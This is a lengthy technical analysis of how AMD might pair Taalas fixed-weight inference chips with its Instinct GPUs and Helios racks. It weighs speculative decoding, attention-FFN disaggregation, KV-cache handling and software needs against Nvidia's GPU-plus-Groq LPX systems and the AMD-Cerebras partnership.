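A draft model that runs on the GPU as a separate program can slow the answer down, even if four out of five of its tokens are right. HC1 takes 59 microseconds per token, which makes *c* about 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.006 for a model that generates 100 tokens per second.

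Drafting doesn't need most of that speed. At *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 5, an instantaneous draft chip would give a speed-up of 3.69, only 5% more than one with *c* = 0.01. A fast chip can also write longer drafts, and ten-token drafts at *c* = 0.01 raise the speed-up to 4.2. But the yield can't exceed 1 / (1 − *a*), which is 5 tokens per pass at *a* = 0.8, however long the draft is. Beyond a certain speed, a better draft model helps more than a faster chip.

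The formula assumes that *a* is the same at every position in the draft. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports measurements on consumer hardware that roughly support this. In the main test, 75% of first tokens survived, then 58%, 45% and 36% at the next three positions. A constant rate of 0.77 would give almost the same numbers. But only two of the five combinations of models and software sped up generation, by 1.40 and 1.57 times.

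The formula also assumes that checking several tokens takes no longer than writing one. This is often false for mixture-of-experts models, because each drafted token may need different experts, which gives the GPU more weights to read. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion weights as the drafter for Qwen3-30B-A3B, using software that read the experts separately for every token. Generation without drafts was fastest for 33 of 37 prompts. With eight drafted tokens, the median speed was about half that of the large model alone. A fixed draft chip would remove the drafting time but not the time spent reading extra weights.

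#### Experiments with separate draft chips

Several groups have placed the two models on different kinds of processor. *Mirror Speculative Decoding* (2025) proposes drafting on the neural processing units that many computers and phones now contain. *HeteroReason* (2026) describes an earlier system, DFVG, that drafts on a reconfigurable chip and checks on a GPU. In DuoDecoding, the GPU checks one draft while the other processor generates the next.

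The study closest to a Taalas-style draft chip is by Manohararajah and Thangarasa. They first tested a setup without a separate draft chip, running a 1.7-billion-weight draft model and gpt-oss-120b on the same B300. It answered a single user 4.7 to 8 times more slowly than gpt-oss-120b alone. The draft model's many short passes took up most of the time.

They then simulated the same arrangement with their planned chip, which would draft a token in 50 microseconds. The acceptance figures come from real models, but the speeds are simulated. For one user, the speed-up ranged from 2.3 to 6.6 times across five large models and various tasks. It was highest for mathematics and code, where the next token is easier to guess, and lowest for open conversation. HC1 is about as fast as their design, so a fixed chip with an equally good draft model should give similar results.

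But a separate chip also has to beat drafting methods that already work well on GPUs. Many operators attach to the large model a small extra layer that drafts from the model's intermediate results. One such layer makes the large model Kimi K3 run 2.15 times as fast for a single user, according to its developer. In simulations by Manohararajah and Thangarasa, the same model runs 2.65 times as fast with their chip. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a gain of around a quarter over software that needs no additional hardware.

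The gain from any kind of drafting also shrinks as more users share the GPU, because checking drafts uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. With 16 users, the extra layer for Kimi K3 gives a speed-up of only 1.51 times. A draft chip therefore suits operators who sell fast answers to a few users at a time. Nvidia suggests the same use for its LPUs.

#### When the large model changes

A draft model works best when trained to imitate one particular large model. Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared a draft model trained for Qwen3-Next-80B with Qwen3-1.7B, a general model of the same size and family. With six drafted tokens, each pass yielded 4.18 tokens with the specialized model and 3.32 with the general one, which correspond to acceptance rates of about 0.82 and 0.73 in the formula. At the best draft length for each model, the simulated speed-ups were 4.37 and 3.13.

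This gives some idea of what happens if an operator replaces the large model but keeps the draft chip. The chip was made to imitate the old model, so it becomes a general draft model for the new one, and its acceptance rate falls. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the speed-up at *c* = 0.01 and *k* = 5 would drop from 3.5 to 1.9. The answers would still be the new model's, and the operator could switch drafting off if it no longer helped. A LoRA adapter might recover some of the loss.

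A new vocabulary is a harder problem. The chips exchange token numbers, and the same number can stand for different text in different vocabularies. Llama 3.1 8B could draft for the larger Llama 3.1 models, which share its vocabulary, but it couldn't draft directly for a DeepSeek or Qwen model. Drafting for those models would need a translation step, and some tokens have no exact counterpart in the other vocabulary.

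HC1's short context matters less when the chip drafts text for a GPU to check than it does in other uses. The chip could keep only the last few thousand tokens of a long conversation. Its guesses might be worse as a result, but the GPU would check them against the full text.

### Attention on GPUs, feed-forward layers on fixed chips

In attention-FFN disaggregation (AFD), the GPU keeps the KV caches and runs attention, while the fixed-model chips run the feed-forward layers. Nvidia splits decode this way between its Rubin GPUs and its LPUs. The split would let Taalas's technology handle longer contexts, because the caches would no longer have to fit in the fixed-model chips' SRAM.

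The disadvantage is that the chips must communicate in the middle of every layer. The GPU finishes attention and sends the token's vector to the fixed-model chip, which runs the feed-forward layer and sends the result back. The GPU can't start the next layer until it receives that result. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* notes that these transfers lie on the critical path, so any delay in them delays the token.

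#### The traffic for one token

DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers and a vector width of 7,168. At 16 bits, each vector takes up 14,336 bytes. With two transfers per layer, a token causes 122 transfers and about 1.75 MB of traffic. (Hadidi counts 116 for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same shape, because three of its layers have no experts and can stay on the GPU.)

At 1,000 tokens per second for one user, the transfers add up to 1.75 GB per second, which a modern link carries easily. Timing is a much tighter limit, because all 122 transfers for each token must fit within one millisecond. That allows about 8 microseconds per transfer, even if computation took no time.

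Hadidi assumes a delay of 0.5 to 2 microseconds for each step across the fast links inside a tightly connected group of chips, and 4 to 8 microseconds across an ordinary data-centre network. Even if each transfer takes only one such step, this makes a large difference:

| Delay per transfer | Total for 122 transfers | Left for computation at 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 µs | 61 µs | 939 µs |
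| 2 µs | 244 µs | 756 µs |
| 4 µs | 488 µs | 512 µs |
| 8 µs | 976 µs | 24 µs |

AFD would also lose much of HC1's speed. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so it needs 64 transfers per token. At one microsecond each, the transfers alone would take longer than the 59 microseconds HC1 now needs to produce a whole token. An MI455X would also need about 115 microseconds per token to read the 16-bit attention weights, so the system could generate at most 5,600 tokens per second. That is a third of HC1's speed, but nearly four times the limit for the MI455X alone.

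A variant called core-attention disaggregation would avoid reading those weights by keeping all the weights, including those for attention, on the fixed-model chip. The GPU would only compare queries with stored keys and mix the values. In a system made only of GPUs, *FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this variant reached 68% to 78% of the throughput of ordinary AFD, partly because it overloaded the GPUs that held the weights. A chip with separate circuits for every weight might not have that problem, but the design would still need two transfers per layer.

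#### Keeping both kinds of chip busy

With a single user, the GPU waits while the fixed-model chip works, and the other way round. Operators avoid this by dividing users into groups. While the GPU runs attention for one group, the other chip runs the feed-forward layer for another. If all layers are alike, Hadidi gives the time per token as

number of layers × the larger of (one full round trip, number of groups × the slowest stage)

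Suppose that for each layer, attention takes 5 microseconds, each of the two transfers takes 4 and the feed-forward step takes 1. Each layer then takes 14 microseconds and all 61 take 854, so each user in a single group gets about 1,170 tokens per second. A second group can use the idle time and run at the same speed, which doubles the total output. With four groups, attention takes 20 microseconds per layer for all of them, and each user's speed falls to about 820 tokens per second. Adding groups can keep the transfers from raising the operator's costs, but it can't make an individual answer faster.

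Attention takes longer as the KV cache grows during a conversation, while the feed-forward time stays the same, as *Analytical Provisioning for Attention-FFN Disaggregated LLM Serving under Stochastic Workloads* (2026) explains. A ratio of GPUs to fixed-model chips that suits short conversations therefore leaves the fixed-model chips idle for part of the time in long ones.

#### What experiments have found

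Early results for AFD were encouraging. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes one of the first production-quality systems. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) reports a test in which Nvidia H20 GPUs, which have fast memory, ran attention, while Nvidia L40S GPUs, which offer cheap computing power, ran the experts. For the same hardware cost, the mixed system produced up to 3.24 times as many tokens as H20s running vLLM and up to 1.86 times as many as H20s running Nvidia's own software. In a separate test with one type of GPU, dividing users into two groups multiplied throughput by 1.9.

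Fu and colleagues later tested AFD against a stronger alternative, using three mixture-of-experts models on a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs with very fast links. The alternative kept attention and experts on the same GPUs but spread the experts over many of them, which frees memory for KV caches much as AFD does. AFD was 1.3 to 2.36 times as fast as a simple four-GPU version of this system, but only 0.99 to 1.17 times as fast as the best version.

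They attribute the result to two gains and one loss. GPUs without expert weights can hold larger batches, and each step is shorter because the experts run on other GPUs. But the GPUs that run the experts serve no requests of their own. For Qwen3-235B with 16,000 tokens of context, the two gains together gave a factor of 1.28. One GPU in 12 ran only experts, so the overall gain was 1.28 × 11/12, or 1.17.

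Fixed-model chips could run the feed-forward layers, which would free all the GPUs for attention. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the gain per attention GPU was a factor of 1.08 to 1.39. They calculate that it would reach up to 1.76 if the feed-forward layers took no time at all, or up to 2.48 with speculative decoding as well. These figures exclude the price of the additional chips. At a factor of 1.76, an operator with 100 GPUs would do better to buy more GPUs if the feed-forward chips cost more than 76 GPUs.

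Hadidi is more sceptical. He modelled future AI models and chips, including the GPUs needed for prefill, and found that AFD changed the requests served per kilowatt by between −10.4% and +8.1%. The best case arose because the power budget happened to fit eleven sets of prefill chips instead of ten. Hadidi's catalogue of chips includes HC1, but the main comparison doesn't include model-specific chips, so it doesn't rule out a larger gain with fixed weights.

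Slower links make AFD much less attractive. *OpWeave* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on H100 servers connected by Ethernet. With Gemma-3-27B, each token passed through 124 stages, and the hardware was idle about half the time. In some tests AFD couldn't reach 40 tokens per second per user. The paper's own system is more flexible about where it divides the model and needed only about 21 stages on average. It was up to 1.78 times cheaper than the best alternative.

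Li and colleagues also simulated adding a second type of GPU to their system. This cut the cost by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.14 on average, so most of the benefit came from dividing the model well. However, the GPUs in that test were fairly similar. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) reports a simulated throughput gain of up to 2.06 times when each stage has a chip designed for it, but only for workloads with a lot of prefill. Separating attention from the feed-forward layers helped only if the two ran on truly different hardware, a condition that a GPU and a ROM chip meet.

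None of these experiments tests the speed at which a Taalas chip would be most useful. *MegaScale-Infer* allows up to 150 milliseconds per token, or about 7 tokens per second. Steps in *FastAFD* take about 30 milliseconds, which gives about 33 tokens per second. Both measure how many users a system can serve at an ordinary speed. At 1,000 tokens per second, a delay of a few microseconds that hardly mattered in those experiments could use up half the time available for each token.

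### What happens when the model changes

The arrangements also differ in how long the fixed-model chips stay useful. The table compares the arrangements when the model on the GPUs changes.

| Arrangement | Light retraining | New model, same shape and vocabulary | New shape and vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Prefill–decode split | Works if an adapter can copy the change | New chips | New chips, perhaps a new base design |
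| Speculative decoding | Slightly less speed-up | Less speed-up | Drafting stops without translation |
| AFD | Works if an adapter can copy the change | New chips | New chips, perhaps a new base design |

With routing, the operator can replace the GPU model every week without touching the fixed-model chips. The fixed model will still become outdated, because the GPUs will eventually run cheap small models that outperform it, but the operator can gradually send it a smaller share of requests. A draft chip also loses value gradually, as long as new GPU models keep the same vocabulary.

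With either the prefill–decode split or AFD, the fixed-model chips and the GPUs must use exactly the same model. When the operator wants a new model, the GPUs have to run all of it until new chips arrive, which would take at least two months by Taalas's estimate. The GPUs therefore need enough memory for the whole model. At 8 bits per weight, a model of R1's size takes up 671 GB, which would fill one MI455X and more than half of another. The operator would also lose the fixed-model chips' extra speed or capacity during the wait, just when many users want to try the new model.

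Hadidi estimates that committing to hardware before the models are known reduces the number of requests a system can serve on time by a median of 36%. Rearranging the work on the same hardware reduced the loss to 9%. An operator with an AFD system could still move GPUs between tasks or regroup users, but it couldn't load the next model's feed-forward weights into the fixed-model chips it already owns.

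## What the chips need to work in AMD's racks and software

HC1 is already a card that fits an ordinary server, so AMD could put Taalas chips beside its GPUs with little new hardware. This setup would be enough for routing requests or drafting tokens. To split the work inside each model layer between the two chips, AMD would need a new Taalas chip with faster connections, and probably a new rack tray or GPU package. AMD hasn't said which approach it intends to take.

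### The Helios rack

Helios is AMD's rack for its newest GPUs, designed to work as one large computer. At the July launch, AMD (2026) said it holds 72 Instinct MI455X GPUs in 18 trays of four. According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), it also has 18 EPYC processors, the general-purpose chips that run the operating system and feed data to the GPUs. ROCm is the software that lets programs use the GPUs.

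| | One MI455X | Helios rack |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 432 GB | 31 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 1,700 TB/s |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | about 40 quadrillion | 2.9 quintillion |
| Links to other GPUs in the rack | about 3.6 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Links to other racks | about 0.6 TB/s | 43 TB/s |

The link speeds come from The Stack, which quotes figures AMD gave before the launch. These figures probably count traffic in both directions. Inside the rack, the GPUs communicate through UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators, which AMD runs over Ethernet. Ordinary Ethernet connects the racks.

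AMD gave no power figure for the rack in its launch announcement, but it measures its biggest orders in gigawatts. Anthropic, for example, plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X GPUs.

Helios has only just reached customers. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter of 2026. Lisa Su told analysts on 3 November that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle were running their latest models on their first racks. Some of this work was still testing, at least at Meta, according to a Reuters report cited by Park (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"*. Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were due to start shipping systems.

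AMD's engineers must get a new rack working at several of the world's largest AI companies while they decide what to do with Taalas.

### Cards in ordinary servers

The quickest route is to leave Helios unchanged and put HC1-style cards in separate servers nearby. A ten-card server draws about 2.5 kW, which fans can cool, while Helios is liquid-cooled. If a model goes out of use, a technician can replace the cards.

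The cards could also share a server with Instinct GPUs. In July, AMD launched the MI350P, a GPU on a PCI Express card with 144 GB of HBM. AMD tested eight of them in a Dell server and estimated that such a server would cost about $327,000. Adding an HC1 card, at the $2,000 assumed earlier, would raise that by less than 1%.

PCI Express is fast enough to copy a KV cache once. A full-width fifth-generation slot carries about 64 GB/s each way, so it can copy the 131 MB cache for a 1,000-token prompt in 2 milliseconds. But PCI Express is far too slow for a card to keep its cache in a GPU's memory and read it back for every token. The table shows how long one read would take for Llama 3.1 8B with 8,192 tokens of context, which requires a 1.07 GB cache.

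| Where the fixed-model chip reads the cache | Bandwidth | Time per token | Limit on tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory, over PCI Express | 64 GB/s | 17 ms | 60 |
| GPU memory, over the Helios links | about 1.8 TB/s | 0.6 ms | 1,700 |
| HBM in the same package | 23.3 TB/s | 0.05 ms | 21,700 |

So cards in ordinary servers would keep HC1's limit of a few thousand tokens of context. The GPU could run attention and exchange only small vectors with the card, but for a large model, delays over an ordinary data-centre network would alone add about half a millisecond or more per token. Drafting needs only one round trip per draft. Even at 8 microseconds each way, that adds less than 1% to the 1.9 milliseconds gpt-oss-120b takes to check a draft.

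A model too large for one card also needs fast connections between cards. A model the size of DeepSeek R1 would need 34 HC2 chips, spread across four ten-card servers. At the 12,000 tokens per second that Taalas simulated, each token takes 83 microseconds, and even three hops between servers over an ordinary network would use a noticeable part of that time.

### Taalas circuits in the rack or the GPU package

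Everything about a closer combination is inference, because AMD has confirmed only that it will develop systems with both technologies.

AMD could put a tray of Taalas chips inside the Helios rack. By Hadidi's estimates of link delays, the chips would then be close enough to the GPUs for the two to split each layer at about 1,000 tokens per second. But HC1 connects through PCI Express, so Taalas would have to design a base chip that can use UALink. AMD would also have to make room for the tray. Replacing one of the 18 GPU trays would remove four GPUs and 1.7 TB of HBM, about 6% of the rack's total. The new tray would also need to fit the rack's power supply and liquid cooling.

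AMD could go further and put a Taalas chip in the same package as the GPU. It already builds its GPUs from several smaller chips. The MI455X combines them with 12 stacks of HBM using what AMD (2025) calls 3.5D packaging, in which some chips sit side by side and others are stacked. AMD could add a Taalas chip, which has fixed weights, and use the HBM to hold the KV cache.

To see what this could gain, suppose that HC1's circuits were in the same package as an MI455X and passed data to it without delay. HC1 takes 59 microseconds per token with short contexts. Adding the time to read the KV cache from HBM gives a rough upper limit for one user of Llama 3.1 8B:

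| Context | MI455X alone, 16-bit weights | MI455X with fixed weights in the package | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 1,360 tokens per second | 9,500 tokens per second | 7 times |
| 131,072 tokens | 700 tokens per second | 1,260 tokens per second | 1.8 times |

Fixed weights don't reduce the traffic from the cache, so the gain shrinks in long conversations, which need the HBM most. Compressing the cache would help.

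With one 20-billion-weight chip in each of its 72 GPU packages, a Helios rack could hold a model of 1.44 trillion weights. If each chip held a different part of the model, AMD would need 144 custom masks, costing up to $43 million by the earlier estimate. At HC1's 200 watts per card, the chips would add about 14 kW of heat to the rack. They might add more, because the 200-watt figure is for a chip with most of its layers idle.

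The commercial problem looks harder to solve than the heat. A GPU package with fixed weights is made for one model, so AMD would need to know how many customers want that model before assembling some of its most expensive products. When the model goes out of use, the GPU still works, but the Taalas chip is useless and can't be removed. A faulty Taalas chip could also ruin the whole package, including the HBM, unless AMD caught the fault before assembly. A new model would take longer than Taalas's two months, because packaging with HBM adds steps that HC1 doesn't need. Futurum thinks AMD was partly paying for that two-month cycle. If so, it makes little sense to tie the chips to a product that changes once a year.

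AMD also can't produce a new package soon. If it started designing one when the deal closed in November 2026, worked as quickly as OpenAI did on Jalapeño, and needed another six months for fabrication, the first chips would arrive in early 2028. AMD plans the MI500 series for 2027 and the MI600 series for 2028, so the MI600 is the earliest GPU on the roadmap that could plausibly include Taalas circuits. AMD published those dates two weeks before it announced the Taalas agreement, and has not linked either series to Taalas.

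Separate cards therefore seem more likely to be the first product. A tray in the rack could follow if Taalas redesigns its base chip.

### What the software has to do

Much of ROCm consists of compilers and libraries for writing fast GPU programs. A fixed-model chip needs few of these because its main operations are built into the circuit. It does need a driver that passes in a prompt, loads any adapter, sets options such as the maximum answer length, and returns the tokens. Taalas must already have most of this software, because it runs HC1 behind a public service.

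AMD said in July that PyTorch, vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face's software already worked on the MI455X. vLLM and SGLang are open-source serving programs, which queue users' requests, group them into batches and manage the KV caches. Both can run prefill and decode on separate GPUs and support speculative decoding. AMD hasn't announced support for a Taalas chip in ROCm or in either program.

How much new code AMD needs depends on the arrangement. For routing, a serving program can treat the Taalas card as another server that accepts and returns text. Drafting would require changes to programs that normally run the draft model on their own GPUs. Splitting every layer would take the most work, because the GPU's program would have to stop twice per layer to exchange data with a chip it doesn't control.

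#### Preparing the model and scheduling requests

The GPU copy of the rounded model can be slow if engineers use it only for testing, but it would have to be fast in a prefill–decode split, where it would process customers' prompts.

The scheduler, the part of a serving program that determines what runs next, would have to let the card generate each answer without interruption. On a GPU, the program typically steps in after every token to add new requests and remove finished ones. Chen's H100 lost 3 milliseconds per token to launch overhead, and HC1 would generate about 50 tokens in that time. So the card has to select each token, feed it back and detect the end of the answer by itself, with the host computer involved only at the start and the end.

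That suits a card serving one user at a time. If several users share the card, a scheduler has to choose whose token enters the first layer next. An ordinary serving program on an EPYC processor would probably be too slow to make that choice for every token, so Taalas would have to build the scheduler into the chip.

#### Moving the KV cache

A GPU handing a prompt over to a Taalas chip can send each layer's keys and values while it computes the next layer. For a 1,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's keys and values take up about 4 MB, which takes 0.08 milliseconds to send over a 400-gigabit connection. An H200 needs at least 0.5 milliseconds to compute a layer, so each transfer finishes before the next layer is computed, and the user waits only for the last layer's transfer.

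The software has to rearrange the cached numbers as well as convert them to the Taalas chip's format. Serving programs usually keep the cache in small blocks scattered through GPU memory, while a Taalas chip probably keeps each layer's part close to that layer's circuits. AFD requires no cache conversion, but the software must match each returning vector to the right user and layer within microseconds.

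#### Failed and outdated chips

When a GPU fails, the operator can load its model onto any spare GPU. A failed Taalas card needs a spare with the same model, or a GPU copy that can take over more slowly. Answers in progress lose their caches, so the replacement has to process each prompt again, along with any text the first card had already generated.

A pipeline of chips is more fragile than a single chip because it stops when any chip fails. If each of 34 chips works 99.9% of the time, all 34 work at once only 96.7% of the time, which means about 12 days of interruptions a year. A complete set of spares would double the number of chips. An operator with Instinct GPUs could instead use a GPU in place of a failed chip, if AMD writes the software for it.

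A chip can also fail by producing slightly wrong numbers, which is harder to notice than a crash. Regular test prompts would help detect these errors. If HC1 is fully digital, as Bajić says, a healthy card should produce exactly the same tokens whenever the prompt and settings are the same.

Outdated chips are mostly a record-keeping problem. The scheduler must track which model version and adapter each card has. It must also keep each conversation on one model version, or at least warn the application before switching, because two versions may answer the same question differently.

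### The Cerebras partnership

AMD is already trying to combine Helios with another company's fast chips. In the system that AMD (2026) and Cerebras announced in July, Helios processes prompts and long contexts, and Cerebras's wafer-sized processor generates the answer. The companies call this a single workflow, so the software must handle the same tasks it would need to handle for a Taalas decode chip, including moving KV caches from Instinct GPUs into another chip's SRAM.

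Reports differ on whose system the chips go into. Kwon writes that AMD agreed to integrate Cerebras chips into its own systems this year. According to the announcement, in the first stage Cerebras installs Helios racks in its own data centres and sells the combined service through Cerebras Cloud. This arrangement is easier than building a joint product, because one company operates all the hardware and can fix problems before other operators have to deal with them.

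The service was due in the second half of 2026. There was no sign of a launch by early December, and Cerebras wasn't among the Helios customers Su named in November, although she may not have listed them all. eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* described the service as not yet generally available. In July, Tom's Hardware pointed out that AMD and Cerebras hadn't explained how they would connect the two systems. Cerebras is developing a similar service with Amazon's cloud division, AWS. That service uses Amazon's Trainium chips to process the prompts and Amazon's own networking to connect the systems.

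AMD and Cerebras expect their combined system to produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as Cerebras hardware alone, based on modelling of Kimi 2.6, a model with a trillion weights. The figure therefore estimates how much Cerebras gains from handing prompt processing to AMD's hardware. It doesn't show whether adding Cerebras processors to a Helios system saves energy. It is also a poor guide to a system with Taalas chips, since Taalas's HC1 can probably process short prompts quickly on its own.

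#### Would Taalas duplicate it?

The Cerebras system and Taalas's chips have overlapping uses. AMD presents the Cerebras system as its option for customers who need very low latency, and Su described Taalas to analysts as a maker of chips for low-latency, efficient inference. A customer who wants faster answers than Helios gives would be able to add either kind of hardware.

Cerebras has the clear advantage when models change, because its memory is rewritable, but Taalas needs much less silicon. At 4 bits per weight, a trillion-weight model such as Kimi 2.6 takes up 500 GB. Holding that in SRAM would take 12 Cerebras wafers, with a total area of about 550,000 mm². Fifty Taalas chips with 20 billion weights each would cover about 41,000 mm² if they were the size of HC1. Taalas has yet to show chips with that capacity, and neither count includes enough memory for many long conversations. Still,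 Taalas could use ten times the estimated area and need less silicon than the 12 wafers.

AMD could use this difference to sell both. A customer could start with a new model on Helios and Cerebras, then move it to Taalas chips once demand looked large and steady enough to pay for the masks and cards. The same software could hand over KV caches in both stages. This arrangement may suit Cerebras less than AMD, because Cerebras would lose its customers' largest and most predictable workloads to a company that AMD owns.

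## How Nvidia combines GPUs with Groq chips

Nvidia already makes the kind of system AMD says it will develop. It pairs racks of GPUs with racks of LPUs, the inference chips it builds with technology from the start-up Groq, and the two kinds of chip can work together on a single token. LPUs keep the model's weights in rewritable SRAM, so an operator can load a new model without buying new chips. Nvidia's system therefore provides good evidence about combining two kinds of chip, but little evidence about the risk of building one model into a circuit.

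### From licence to production in eight months

In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's inference technology in a deal that reportedly cost $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. It also hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and president, Sunny Madra, according to the Chinese trade site CBINEWS (*英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速*, 2026). Nvidia unveiled the Groq 3 LPU in March 2026. On 24 August, Nvidia (2026) announced that Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs, was in full production.

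The reported price is about seven times the most that AMD may pay for Taalas, but Groq's technology was much further along. Taalas had one demonstration chip with one small model. Groq, which remains a separate company, says that more than six million developers have used its cloud service and that it runs LPUs in data centres in several parts of the world.

Some former Groq engineers are suing the company's board over its deal with Nvidia. They allege that the deal gave Nvidia both the LPU and the team that built it, while the board kept billions from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*).

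### Who uses LPX

Full production means factories are making the racks in volume, but customers may not be running them yet. The cloud company Nebius is the first announced customer and plans to offer LPX through its inference service, Token Factory. Groq plans to follow, with Dell helping to supply the hardware.

Nvidia's GPU racks are further along than LPX. CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius are among the companies already running the Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack of 72 Rubin GPUs that LPX is meant to work with, according to a list reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). No customer appears to have announced a working LPX service by early December. Nvidia was still showing LPX at a conference in Washington on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Introduces Groq 3 LPX, Highlights OpenShell for AI-Agent Security*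 (2026).

LPUs may have more buyers than Nvidia has named. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI is among the AI companies evaluating them. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* (2026) reports an estimate that the manufacturer Foxconn will deliver 6,000 LPX racks in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027. The 2026 deliveries would include 1.5 million LPUs and provide one LPX rack for every two Vera Rubin NVL72 racks expected this year. But the estimate comes from unconfirmed supply-chain reports. If deliveries began with full production in late August, Foxconn would have to ship about 1,400 racks a month to deliver 6,000 by the end of the year.

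### How GPUs and LPUs share the work

The table gives Nvidia's figures for the LPX rack, with the compute figure for one LPU calculated from that of an eight-chip tray.

| | One LPU | LPX rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 256 |
| SRAM | 500 MB | 128 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth | 150 TB/s | about 40,000 TB/s |
| Operations per second | 1.2 quadrillion, at 8 bits | 315 quadrillion |
| Links between LPUs | 2.5 TB/s | 640 TB/s |

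An LPX rack has about 24 times the memory bandwidth of AMD's Helios rack but less than half a percent of its memory capacity. Nvidia therefore leaves the KV caches on the GPUs, which have far more memory. Each tray also contains up to 384 GB of ordinary memory, but Nvidia treats the SRAM as the main working memory.

Nvidia offers three ways to combine the racks: splitting prefill from decode, drafting tokens on the LPUs, and attention–feed-forward disaggregation (AFD), which divides every layer between the two chips. Its technical description concentrates on AFD. A request goes through these steps:

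1. **Routing.** Dynamo, Nvidia's software for coordinating inference, decides where to send the request based on how quickly the user needs the answer. Work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight, can stay on the GPUs alone.
2. **Prefill.** The Rubin GPUs process the prompt and build the KV cache.
3. **Decode.** For each new token, the GPUs run attention and the LPUs run the feed-forward layers, or the chosen experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The token's vector passes back and forth in every layer.

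Dynamo also has to keep fast requests out of long queues and move the vectors with little delay. AMD would need software that does the same if it split layers between Instinct GPUs and Taalas chips.

The LPUs make the timing easier to control because a compiler schedules all their calculations and transfers before the model runs. The hardware also corrects small differences between the chips' clocks so that hundreds of LPUs can stay synchronized. A GPU schedules much of its work as it runs, so only the LPU half of the loop is this predictable.

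#### Why separate racks can be fast enough

Nvidia put the LPUs in separate racks from the GPUs, even though the two may have to exchange data twice per layer. Nvidia's main example is a service that gives each user about 400 tokens per second, or one every 2.5 milliseconds. Even at the highest delay Hadidi gives for an ordinary data-centre network, the 122 transfers per token for a model like DeepSeek R1 would take just under 1 millisecond, leaving about 1.5 milliseconds for computation.

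AMD could therefore probably use separate racks for a service at this speed, but it would need faster links to reach 1,000 tokens per second.

### The claim of 35 times the throughput

Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin NVL72 and LPX together deliver up to 35 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72, its rack of older Blackwell GPUs. The comparison is for a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion weights, a prompt of 400,000 tokens and a speed of about 400 tokens per second per user. Nvidia published the number when it introduced LPX, months before full production, so the number is probably a projection.

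The ratio depends heavily on the speed chosen for the comparison. GPUs lose most of their throughput at high speeds per user, as the example from Shan and colleagues showed. If 400 tokens per second is close to the most a GB200 can reach with this model, its throughput at that speed is tiny, and almost any faster system will look many times better. The ratio would probably be much smaller at 50 tokens per second, which is fast enough for someone reading an answer.

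The comparison also includes a new generation of GPUs, and Nvidia claims a similar gain for those GPUs without LPX. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*, Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin NVL72 delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 NVL72, a newer rack than the GB200. This suggests that the Groq chips account for much less than a factor of 35, though dividing 35 by 30 wouldn't give the gain from LPX because the second claim is for coding tasks with 140,000 tokens of context.

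Nvidia estimates that an operator could earn up to 5 times as much revenue per megawatt with Vera Rubin alone as with GB200 NVL72, and up to 10 times as much after adding LPX. By that estimate, adding LPX at most doubles the revenue per megawatt of Vera Rubin alone. The estimate depends on how much more customers will pay for fast tokens, and Nvidia has an obvious incentive to be optimistic about that.

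An operator deciding whether to buy LPX needs to know how much it adds to the same number of Rubin GPUs at the same power and cost. AMD's customers will need the equivalent comparison between Helios with and without Taalas chips, rather than a comparison with an old Instinct GPU, which could make almost any new system look impressive.

### The one outside speed test

Artificial Analysis ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on LPX with 100,000 tokens of context and measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second. A 1,000-token answer at that speed takes about 0.3 seconds. Nvidia says the next fastest platform was a quarter as fast, which would be roughly 850 tokens per second.

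The comparison wasn't quite fair. StorageReview notes that LPX ran on a private service that wasn't yet open to customers, while the competitors' results came from live public services. Those services may have been handling other users at the same time. LPX would probably still lead in a fairer test, because other customers' traffic seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference by itself.

HC1 is five times as fast as LPX was in this test, but it runs a model with about a quarter as many weights and can hold only a few thousand tokens of context. LPX is evidence that a system can combine very fast generation with a long context, which AMD would hope to achieve by adding a GPU to a Taalas chip.

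It is less clear whether AFD produced this speed. At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 microseconds. When Li and colleagues split the similar Gemma 3 27B this way, each token passed through 124 stages. With the same number of stages, Gemma 4 would have about 2.3 microseconds per stage for calculation and transfer together. That would be very hard to achieve over an ordinary data-centre network.

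Nvidia may have achieved this result with much faster links, or with speculative decoding that produced several tokens per pass. The LPUs could also have done all of the decoding, since the model's weights need only 31 GB at 8 bits and the rack has 128 GB of SRAM. On the day it announced the result, Nvidia wrote that GPUs and LPUs "jointly compute every layer", but that was a general description of the system. Nvidia didn't specify in its press release which arrangement the test used.

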